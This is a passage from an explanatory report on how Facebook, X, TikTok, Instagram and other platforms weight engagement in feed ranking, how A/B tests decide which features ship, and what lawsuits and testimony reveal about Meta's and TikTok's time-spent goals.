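In simulations, combining this reward with rankings tailored to left, centre and right made the articles people chose more extreme and more polarised. An experiment with human participants compared a list that used both ranking rules with one that used neither, so the experiment alone can't separate their effects. It measured what people chose to read and did not track whether their opinions changed.

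### The price of an angry face

Facebook's angry emoji is a good example of how a company revises a weight. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses leaked documents to reconstruct how the emoji's value changed.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

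Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the article's emphasis on anger, since Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight. This is a fair point about intent. Users also clicked the angry face only about 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. If the two emoji were worth four points each, angry reactions would have contributed less than 2% of the points from those three buttons.

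However, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, low-quality news and toxic political posts, so weighting every emoji equally still gave those posts extra reach. After the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before. Metz quotes a document in which staff choosing the weight had consulted the communications team on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

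Until the 2020 revision, Facebook counted a comment consisting of a single full stop as worth 15 likes, and people seeking a wider audience exploited this. To encourage live video, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600. According to an internal document, this caused several poor-quality videos to spread very rapidly. The company capped the weight at 60 after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

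Facebook also judged MSI, its feed's meaningful-interaction target, by older measures of engagement, and kept it only as far as it brought people back. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September the company had picked 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

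### X: two sets of published weights

Twitter (now X) put its recommendation code online in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter had to publish the formula's weights separately because engineers changed them too often to keep them in the code.

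In 2026 the company, by then part of the same group as Musk's AI developer xAI, published a new system in stages. PPC Land reported the first release on January 20, and Musk's promise of updates every four weeks. The documentation, as quoted by helloai, states: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A neural network called Phoenix now learns from users' histories, replacing hundreds of hand-written inputs in the older code.

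People still chose the weights. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on August 13 X added the working weights and the code that filters posts. The main published values compare as follows.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
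| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | Not used | 0.004 |
| Report | About −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures for likes, reposts and replies come from Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics published an early reading of the file that put a reply at 27. Both reply figures may be right, since Narayanan noticed that Twitter had already changed the file once after releasing it.

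*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside, AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action. The formula does not count reports that other people have made. With a weight of 0.5, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score. With a weight of -234, a 0.02% chance of a report, or one in 5,000, subtracts about 0.047 and nearly cancels the like's contribution. Readers of such tables often mistake the weights for exchange rates. When the August numbers came out, many users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

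According to comments in the code, the weights also compensate for how often people take each action. Few people report a post or copy its link, so those predictions need large multipliers to affect the score noticeably. The size of a weight is therefore weak evidence of how highly a company values an action. Even at a weight of 0.004 per second, ten expected seconds of attention add 0.04 to the score, almost as much as that 10% chance of a like, though the way the model scales its predictions may change the comparison in practice.

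The newer system predicts about sixty things, and the most striking addition is viewing time in seconds. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for leaving out how long people pause on a post, arguing that a feed built on pauses will promote trashy content that people can't help staring at.

After adding up the terms, the code adjusts the score. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow, by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25%. The code may also raise one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it finally spaces out similar posts.

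X also raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for certain original posts when the poster and the viewer follow each other. With the basic August weights, the political jibe still scores higher than the holiday photograph, at 0.225 to 0.15. But if the photograph comes from a friend whose post qualifies for the bonus and the jibe comes from a stranger, the photograph scores 0.30 and the jibe about 0.17. Like Facebook in 2018, X made replies count for more between people who know each other.

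### TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn

TikTok's formula became public through a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the *New York Times* described an internal document, written to explain the recommender to employees without technical training, with this simplified equation:

score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

P is a predicted probability, E is an expected playing time, and V is the value that TikTok assigns to each. The equation follows the general form, with viewing time alongside likes and comments. According to the document, the company's ultimate goal was more daily active users, which it pursued through two measures, retention and time spent. The published equation omits the V values, so readers can't tell whether a short video that people love would rank above a long one that they merely finish.

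Instagram's ranking formula includes predictions of displeasure. ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait*, which summarises the companies' engineering publications, describes a "value model" that adds points for likely actions such as saving a post and subtracts points if the user seems likely to tap "See Fewer Posts Like This". More than a thousand models support Instagram's recommendations.

Other recent changes affect how systems gather candidates before scoring them. In March 2026 LinkedIn replaced five separate systems for this with one language model, which turns each member and each post into text and matches them by meaning. YouTube has developed PLUM, in which a language model generates short codes for the videos a person might watch next. ByteByteGo presents this shift as a remedy for engagement bait, such as posts asking people to comment "DONE", because a post has to match the reader's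 interests before it can be scored.

Both designs still use engagement data. LinkedIn's model takes as input a list of the posts a member recently engaged with and each post's engagement statistics, and its accuracy improved by about 15% when engineers found a better way to express popularity counts. PLUM learns from what users do, and one of its reported successes is a 4.96% rise in the click-through rate on YouTube's short videos. ByteByteGo acknowledges that matching by meaning also allows a new trick, writing posts to fit popular subjects.

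People who have worked on these systems disagree less than the public argument might suggest. Stray told Hendrix that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta, said in the same interview that engagement terms still dominate. The published formulas fit both statements, since most of X's positive weights are on user actions, and YouTube uses surveys alongside clicks and minutes watched.

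### What the formulas leave out

Even with a complete list of weights, an outsider could not reproduce anyone's feed. The predictions come from models trained on records of users' behaviour, which Narayanan argues platforms can't release without violating users' privacy. Two companies with identical weights but different users would show different posts. In 2023 Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, fearing that people would use it to evade detection. Yet platforms increasingly use such models to push borderline posts down the feed without telling anyone.

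X's August 2026 release filled part of that gap. It showed that a separate system decides whether a post may appear at all, and that 26 of that system's checks apply only to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The final order can still differ from the ranking, because the software that inserts ads rearranges posts to keep ads next to suitable ones. The code also contains scoring methods that are off by default, and X can change the settings after publishing them.

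Facebook's ranking weights and its penalty for harmful posts failed in combination, though each would have looked reasonable on paper. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score, which was enough to bury a typical post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. A post with that score stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

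No one can infer the size of an effect from a multiplier alone. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. Narayanan warned that those posts did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people, because a higher score changes who sees a post and their reactions change later predictions, so the final increase could be less than double or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had run an A/B test.

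## Companies' own experiments: how tests decide which features ship

An A/B test can settle something as small as the look of a box on a web page. The Microsoft team behind MSN's property site tested six designs for a "Find a home" box, one of them the existing design, and judged them by average revenue per user. The winner raised revenue by almost 10%, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Large platforms run thousands of such tests, and a typical feature goes through these steps:

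1. **Hypothesis.** A team proposes a change and names the metric it should improve.
2. **Small test.** A few users get the change first, in case it is broken. Microsoft's search engine then widens the test to about 10% of users, with another 10% for comparison, according to Bing (2013).
3. **Measurement.** Analysts look at the primary metric, which the test is meant to improve, and at guardrail metrics. Each result has a margin of error. A change of −0.3% ± 0.2% is a small but clear fall, while −0.3% ± 0.5% could be no change at all.
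4. **Launch review.** Staff and managers decide whether to release the feature, revise it or drop it.
5. **Team goal.** Months later, the company credits the team with the combined gain over the holdout group.

Only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve, and only about 10% of the roughly 12,000 experiments that Google ran in 2009 led to changes. These companies therefore test many more ideas than they ship, and their choice of metric largely determines which ones reach users.

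### Twenty small wins

Suppose a company launches any feature that clearly raises time spent, and twenty launches each add 0.5%. The gains multiply:

1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105

Time spent rises by about 10.5%, from 60 minutes a day per user to just over 66, without anyone having to propose making the product harder to stop using. The first launch adds only 18 seconds a day, and none of the others adds much more.

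Suppose another team finds a change that reduces time spent by 0.5% but helps people sleep. If the company doesn't measure sleep, the reviewers see a loss and no gain, so they reject the change under the rule they used to approve the other twenty features. In practice, the twenty gains would probably add up to less than 10.5%, because some features pass by luck. Comparing users with a holdout group corrects for this, but it doesn't show effects on sleep unless the company measures sleep.

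Even a company that wants to measure well-being will struggle to do so in a launch test. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 6,300 survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A 2020 Facebook document described the company's measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

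### How features add minutes and visits

Time spent on an app is the product of two things:

time per user = sessions per user × minutes per session

Familiar design features act mainly on one or the other.

| Feature | What it does | Metric it most directly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Removes the end of the page, where a user might stop | Items seen, session length |
| Autoplay | Starts the next video unless the user intervenes | Watch time, session length |
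| Notifications | Prompt a visit from someone who is doing something else | Sessions, daily active users |
| Streaks | Count consecutive days of use and reset after a missed day | Daily active users, retention |
| Visible like counts | Show which posts are popular and let people compare their own | Likes, comments |

Short-video apps combine several of these. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe one of China's largest. A full-screen video is already playing when the user opens the app, and it repeats until the user swipes to the next one. Each day, the average user receives about 400 videos, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

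TikTok works in a similar way and prepares videos in batches of eight. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2024) quotes internal research in which users who struggled to manage their time blamed, among other things, not knowing what the next video would be. The Attorney General also quotes a guide to using push notifications to get users to "open the App more and stay longer", and cites a presentation that put the point at which new users start to form a habit at 260 videos in their first week. That figure may reflect only a correlation, since people who like an app will watch more videos on it.

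These documents are good evidence of what TikTok wanted the features to do. Measuring how many minutes each feature adds requires a test in which some users go without it.

### Instagram hides the likes

Instagram ran such a test, called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes from viewers but let people see the count on their own posts. The company wanted to reduce the stress that teenagers felt about likes and, according to internal documents, to improve its reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper published through Harvard's Shorenstein Center, sets out the leaked results.

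| Metric | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | Not listed |
| Time spent | −0.29% ± 0.24 | −0.19% ± 0.49 |
| Sessions | −0.28% ± 0.21 | −0.34% ± 0.40 |
| Likes | −1.2% ± 0.3 | −1.0% ± 0.4 |
| Comments | −2.1% ± 0.7 | −2.7% ± 1.0 |

Teenagers liked and commented less, but any change in the time they spent or their number of sessions was too small to distinguish from zero. The company also surveyed about 2,700 younger users in each group. After seven weeks, the average score for how much they cared about likes was 2.80 with counts hidden and 2.92 with counts visible, and the score for comparing their likes with other people's was 2.44 against 2.64. Users with hidden counts found it harder to tell which posts were popular. The score for how good users felt when looking at their feed was almost identical in the two groups, at 3.51 and 3.52.

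A survey of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.075 standard deviations or more. It could therefore have missed an improvement in well-being from hidden likes, even one as big as a large ranking change usually produces. The test measured sessions to within about 0.2 per cent.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram but described the decision as "a judgment call". They cited very positive responses from policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where older users cared little about like counts. The Instagram launch planned for March 2020 did not happen, and a later document discussed blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

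In May 2021 Instagram released an optional setting to hide like counts, which was off by default. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* quotes the company's explanation that some people benefited from not seeing the counts and others found it annoying. The survey partly supports this, since users found popular posts harder to spot. But younger users who had tried hidden counts were more likely than the comparison group to think the change would make Instagram better for them.

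According to a 2021 Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when the default was to show them, while 35% left them hidden when the default was to hide them. Offering a choice was a reasonable response to mixed opinions, but Instagram picked the default that changed the product least. The working paper describes this as protecting commercial interests. The documents show that revenue was part of the discussion, but not that it decided the outcome, and the measured benefit to users was small.

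### A weaker filter for harmful posts

A Facebook experiment called "P(Bad for the World)" showed the trade-off more clearly. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the experiment, based on internal documents. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

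The model made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team explained in its summary why it had tried something else: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The next version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first version had, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

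Sessions were in effect a guardrail metric here, and because they fell, the team weakened a change that otherwise worked. The report doesn't give the size of the fall, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large improvement to keep a tiny fraction of visits. A spokesman said the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. This is compatible with the experiment, since Facebook did act against these posts and the fall in sessions affected only how strongly it acted.

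Employees also told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed a tool that would have notified people who had interacted with false news, and had restricted another that demoted posts attracting hateful comments. They said the executives objected because the tools would mostly affect right-wing publishers or their readers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that politics or reduced usage had stopped either project. If the employees were right, Facebook held back such features to avoid a political backlash as well as to protect engagement.

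### TikTok's sixty-minute prompt

A company can also ship a feature meant to reduce use but judge its success by other measures. TikTok built a tool that, by default, prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In a test, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. According to the Kentucky lawsuit, as described in Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024), TikTok used three measures of success for the tool. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time.

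The lawsuit also quotes an explicit launch criterion. Zhu Wenjia, TikTok's head of research and development, would accept a 5% fall in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users, as long as retention did not drop. For the teenagers in the test, 5% would have been about five and a half minutes. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to the same lawsuit, TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. The actual fall was much smaller than either limit, and Kentucky alleges that the company never tried to make the tool more effective.

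In an internal chat about screen-time features, an employee wrote that the goal was to improve users' experience and so help increase daily active users and retention, "not to reduce the time spent". A separate prompt suggests a break to people who pass 100 minutes, but Kentucky says it appears only when they next open the app.

TikTok called the accusations in this and similar state lawsuits misleading and said it had voluntarily introduced default time limits and other protections. The state's lawyers chose these quotations to win a case, and other documents might make the company look better. Zhu's rule can be read in TikTok's favour, since the company was willing to lose some of its heaviest users' time. But it would not accept any loss of retention and apparently set no minimum for how much the tool had to help.

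### The sleep reminder that kept people up

A well-being feature can backfire even when a company acts in good faith. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended once a user had received one clip, so it changed at most about one in 400 videos in a user's daily feed.

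The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, the eligible group used the app 14.75% more in the small hours and 2.18% more overall, although only 18% of them received a reminder. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, then the difference disappeared.

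Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users so little celebrity content that it could not learn whether they liked it. The reminders gave it new data, and it adjusted these users' feeds. After the campaign they received more videos about games, anime and sports, and categories generally gained more if celebrity fans had already been seeing a lot of them. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking system does not select, did not change.

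The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers inferred the recommender's learning from changes in people's feeds. In almost every category, including those with little connection to celebrities, users also became more likely to watch the videos they received. The researchers attribute this to better matching within each category but can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform. The comparison group did not receive similar celebrity clips without the bedtime message, so the experiment can't isolate the message's effect. The researchers also did not measure sleep or satisfaction.

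The campaign failed as a sleep aid, but it would easily have passed a launch criterion based on time spent. One-week tests of recommenders can miss much of an effect like this, since much of it came after the reminders had stopped. The comparison may also understate the effect, because the recommender learns from everyone's data and could have changed the other group's feed too.

### When the metric misleads the company

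Sometimes a metric rises because the product has become worse, which is bad for the company as well. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search long-term goals, so a team that judged the test by these numbers alone would have shipped the bug.

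To find a better metric, the Bing team broke the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

The test fixes the number of users in each group, so a feature can't change that number. Searches per session should fall if people find answers faster, but they can also fall because people give up. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back, and Bing made this measure a key part of its criterion for launching features.

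In a hypothetical example, someone who visits Bing 10 times a month and searches twice per visit does 20 searches a month. A fault that raises this to 2.2 searches per visit increases the total to 22. An improvement might lead the same person to visit 11 times but do only 1.7 searches per visit, which lowers the total to 18.7. If Bing judged changes by total searches, it would choose the fault over the improvement.

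Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn in *Introduction and Motivation* that a company judging launches by revenue alone might cover its site in ads. Bing therefore weighs revenue against sessions and other measures of users' experience. Greg Linden, who worked at Amazon, recalls on the blog glinden (2012) that pop-up ads won their A/B tests there and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' happiness and revenue in the long term.

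### Does a longer test remove the conflict?

Amazon's pop-ups suggest that judging features by their long-term effects might resolve much of the conflict between engagement and users' interests. The best evidence for this comes from a long Facebook experiment, which removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, which means the quality terms had reduced engagement at first but increased it later.

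YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually increased it. In both cases, a two-week launch test would have shown the opposite of the long-term effect.

Short tests can also give a wrong estimate of an effect's size. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time spent was 3% lower after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these three cases, conclude that item surveys can raise retention. They base this on what platforms told them and found no clear public evidence for it.

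Companies still have reasons to rely on short tests. Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. Even a team with a goal set for six to twelve months might have reached its deadline before Facebook's quality terms showed their benefit. Kohavi and colleagues also found that, for several of Bing's key metrics, running a test for longer did not shrink the margin of error, even as more users joined.

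Measuring over a longer period helps most when a product annoys its users, as clickbait and pop-up ads do, because some of those users eventually leave. It helps much less when people keep coming back to something that is bad for them. Two months after the sleep reminder campaign, users were still spending more time on the app in the small hours, which a company tracking long-term engagement would count as a lasting success. TikTok already considered retention as well as minutes in its rule for screen-time tools, and it limited how far the tools could go partly to protect retention.

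A longer test also doesn't measure harm to people other than the user. Someone who enjoys a false story about their neighbours may visit more often for years. Longer tests can correct a company's mistakes about its own interests, but where those interests differ from other people's, the company has to measure something other than engagement and be willing to lose some engagement for it.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that most platforms give quality measures substantial weight in ranking and so accept less engagement, at least in the short run. The platforms' reasons include retention, advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics. In 2022 Facebook tested a model that predicted when users would dismiss a post by tapping an X. Using the model in ranking raised scores for whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

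Nobody outside these companies can say how often they accept such a loss, because the tests that become public are not a fair sample. Microsoft's engineers wrote about the Bing fault to teach others how to run experiments. The results on hidden likes came from a whistleblower, and TikTok's came from lawyers suing the company. Companies also decide which studies to finish. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook Instagram* (2025) describes court filings in which US school districts say Meta ended a 2020 study after it found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely.

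## Internal documents and testimony: stated aims and measured goals

Lawyers suing social media companies have obtained emails, planning documents, lists of goals and test results, and in 2026 executives had to explain some of them to juries. Much of this material concerns Meta, which agreed in August to pay $17 billion to end a trial and settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Readers can use it to compare what the company told the public it was trying to do with what it measured at the time.

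### What a system does and what it is for

Critics who judge companies by their metrics are following the British management theorist and cybernetician Stafford Beer, whose maxim was that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer thought an observer should start from a system's results because its designers' good intentions are a poor guide to them. Senator John Kennedy made a similar point to Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, at a Senate hearing on child safety in January 2024. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Kennedy asked whether they could agree that what you do is what you believe and "everything else is just cottage cheese", and Spiegel agreed.

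Taken literally, Beer's maxim makes every side effect a purpose. Hospitals give some patients infections, but nobody builds a hospital to spread infection. One way to tell a side effect from a purpose is to imagine the effect disappearing while everything else stays the same. Hospital staff would welcome an end to infections, but a hospital that no longer cured anyone would close. By this test, compulsive scrolling is not the purpose of Instagram, since Meta would presumably be happy to have the same visits and revenue without it.

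Every system also involves trade-offs. A hospital could prevent more infections by cancelling half its operations, but its refusal to do so doesn't mean it is indifferent to infection. Some harm comes from mistakes, too. Facebook's penalty for harmful posts failed on the highest-scoring ones because scores had no upper limit, and there is no sign that anyone wanted that result.

The argument is more careful when it rests on cases where a measured goal and a stated aim conflict. How much engagement a company will give up to reduce a feed's harm reveals much more about its priorities than the fact that the feed does some harm. For example, TikTok was willing to accept a 5% drop in the time its heaviest users spent, but no drop in retention, and Facebook weakened a filter for harmful posts because sessions had fallen.

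A company's measured priorities can be enough to predict how its product will behave, but judging what the company intends requires evidence of what its managers knew and which alternatives they turned down. People often confuse the two conclusions. Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers by the parcel. An outsider can predict that the drivers will speed without knowing what the managers want. If the managers read the accident reports and keep the pay scheme, they have accepted the risk, though they still don't want accidents.

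Intent is hard to infer from a feature alone, as with Instagram's beauty filters. Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, dismissed Zuckerberg's testimony about Meta's aims by pointing to what its executives had kept, including visible like counts and filters that imitate plastic surgery. It also reports a lawyer's statement that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted about the filters had raised concerns. Zuckerberg testified that the evidence of harm was weak and that a ban would have been "paternalistic", so Instagram allowed the filters but didn't recommend them. A company might have kept the filters because it cared only about engagement or because it cared a great deal about free expression.

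### Time-spent goals at Meta

Zuckerberg has twice told Congress that Meta's teams do not work to increase the time people spend on its products. In March 2021 he testified that it was "a common misconception that our teams even have goals" of that kind, as quoted in Legally Sociable's *Facebook continues to claim it is about “meaningful social interactions”* (2021). At the January 2024 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted teenagers to use Meta's products more or less. Zuckerberg said he would like the products to be useful enough that teenagers wanted to use them more, and added that Meta did not give the teams running the Instagram and Facebook feeds "a goal to increase the amount of time that people spend".

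Meta did set goals for time spent earlier in its history. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Mark Lanier, the lawyer for a young woman known in court as Kaley, showed jurors in Los Angeles emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. The most quoted target is 12%, and three accounts agree that it was a goal but differ on the details. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, gives it as a goal for 2016. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little' to keep underage users*, which draws on a complaint by the states, spreads it over three years and mentions a further goal of 10% on Instagram between 2016 and 2021. Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* describes it as a rise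 in teenagers' screen time.

In November 2016 an employee wrote to executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent", according to a *New York Times* report carried by the NZ Herald. In the same email, the employee told participating teams to put at least 50% more people on projects for teenagers. In April 2017 staff were using long-term tests to find ways to increase time spent. They compared people whose videos always played automatically with people whose videos never did, and found that autoplay raised total time for some users and displaced other use for the rest.

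Zuckerberg accepted under oath that the goals had existed. "I think we focused on time spent as one of the major engagement goals", he said in a deposition recorded in 2025, which jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026 (Lee, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, 2026). He said the company had focused on other metrics from some point in 2017. He told the Los Angeles jury that he had decided he didn't want teams to have specific goals around time, and that they had concentrated on "utility and value instead" (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026).

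If he was right about the date, the emails from 2014 to 2016 do not contradict what he told Congress, because both statements were in the present tense. But the emails make the word "misconception" seem too favourable to the company, because the belief that Meta's teams had time goals was only about four years out of date.

### Forecasts and goals

A 2022 document is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's account. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle reported from the courtroom in *Takeaways* that it listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these were goals and said they were the growth the company would expect if it did its work well.

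Measured by growth per year, the milestones resemble the targets that Meta says it gave up.

| Figure | Period | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12% target, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s account | One year | 12% |
| 12% target, in the states' account | Three years | 3.8% |
| 10% target for Instagram | 2016 to 2021 | 1.9% |
| Milestones, 40 to 46 minutes | 2023 to 2026 | 4.8% |

The same number can be a forecast, if people respond to a miss by revising their model, or a goal, if they respond by pressing staff to reach it. To classify the milestones, an outsider would need to know whether anyone's rating or bonus depended on them, whether a shortfall would have led Meta to reassign staff, and whether Meta held back features that lowered the figure. It would also help to know whether overshooting to 50 minutes would have worried anyone, since forecasters care about errors in both directions.

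The reported testimony doesn't settle these points. Zuckerberg's answer is ambiguous, because if good work should produce 46 minutes, then 42 minutes suggests that the work wasn't good enough, which is much how managers use targets. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, was less careful with his words. In an internal document quoted by Duffy and colleagues, he credited short videos with a record amount of time spent on Instagram and set himself the "stretch goal" of being on course to overtake TikTok on that measure. Zuckerberg interpreted this as a way of measuring progress against a competitor.

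He also defended time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, on the assumption that people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people also do more of what they are addicted to. Zuckerberg said this could be true but he didn't think it applied to Instagram. His account is weak on this point because a company that treats longer use as evidence of value will count compulsive use as a success unless it also measures something else. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point mathematically in their model of the impulsive and deliberate selves.

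### A target can outlive the team goal

Even if no team at Meta has had a time goal since 2017, time spent could still rise because of other goals. In a Tennessee trial in August 2026, Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company wanted more "sessions" from teenagers, not more time, but admitted that time had been rising too, according to the summary of Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. More sessions mean more time unless each one gets shorter. If a typical user opens the app four times a day for ten minutes each, an increase to 4.6 visits of the same length raises daily use from 40 minutes to 46, the same rise as in the milestones.

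Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, gave the same jury a financial argument that Meta doesn't try to increase time spent. She testified that the longer someone stays, "we actually make less money off of the ads", because Instagram shows the freshest ads first and fewer ads later in the visit (MLex, 2026).

As an invented example, if the first ten minutes of a visit earn Meta 10 cents and each later ten minutes earn 4 cents, a half-hour visit earns 18 cents. Meta would still gain when a user stayed on, but three separate ten-minute visits would earn 30 cents. The decline in ad value during a visit is therefore a good reason to prefer sessions to minutes. It also gives the company a motive to bring people back with notifications.

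Managers can remove time spent from a team's goals without changing the ranking software. X's published formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for every second the viewer will probably spend on it. If Instagram's formula contains a similar term, the feed will keep favouring videos that hold people longer until an engineer changes the weight. Scoring posts on predicted comments and shares can have a similar effect if people who comment also stay longer. The target can also remain in launch criteria, since a team with no time goal may still have to show that its feature didn't reduce use.

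Lyons testified that Instagram's algorithm "is not tuned to maximize time spent" and is tuned "to drive value for people". Both statements could be true if time is one term among many in the formula. But engineers have to translate value into things that software can predict, and the reported testimony doesn't include those things or their weights. Publishing the weights and launch rules, or testing a version of the feed with every time-related term removed, would show how much Instagram still optimises for time spent.

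In 2021 Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, told Congress that Facebook no longer judged teams by time spent but did rely on sessions and on growth in the number of people active over seven days. Senator Chris Coons then asked the company to list the metrics that affected performance ratings and pay, and to say whether Harris was right. Meta (2023) replied that its evaluation process was "holistic" and considered safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content. It said that a team that increased both engagement and problematic content would not count as successful. It didn't list the metrics, and it referred Coons to the same answer when responding to his question about Harris.

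The best evidence in Meta's favour is that some of its changes reduced use. Zuckerberg told Ossoff that one change, which showed people fewer videos, cut time on the platform by more than 50 million hours. This was apparently the change Facebook announced in early 2018, when it gave the figure as hours per day. Lyons said that many features of Instagram's teen accounts, which limit notifications and contact with strangers, cut the time teenagers spend on the app. Both examples suggest that Meta will accept some loss of time, but it made the first change while trying to reverse a fall in comments, likes and reshares, and it launched teen accounts in 2024, when dozens of states were already suing it.

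Executives also argue that targeting teenagers would bring in little revenue. Zuckerberg put teenagers' share of advertising revenue below 1%, and Lyons put it at about 2%. But a company can value young users because they may keep using its product for years. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, Lanier showed jurors a 2020 document in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep returning to Facebook, although Facebook does not allow children that young to join. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn cited internal emails that put a teenager's lifetime value at roughly $270. A document filed in the federal case and published by the California Attorney General (2026) mentions an email in which Meta's chief financial officer asked for updates on goals for teenagers, including one for millions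 of teenage users.

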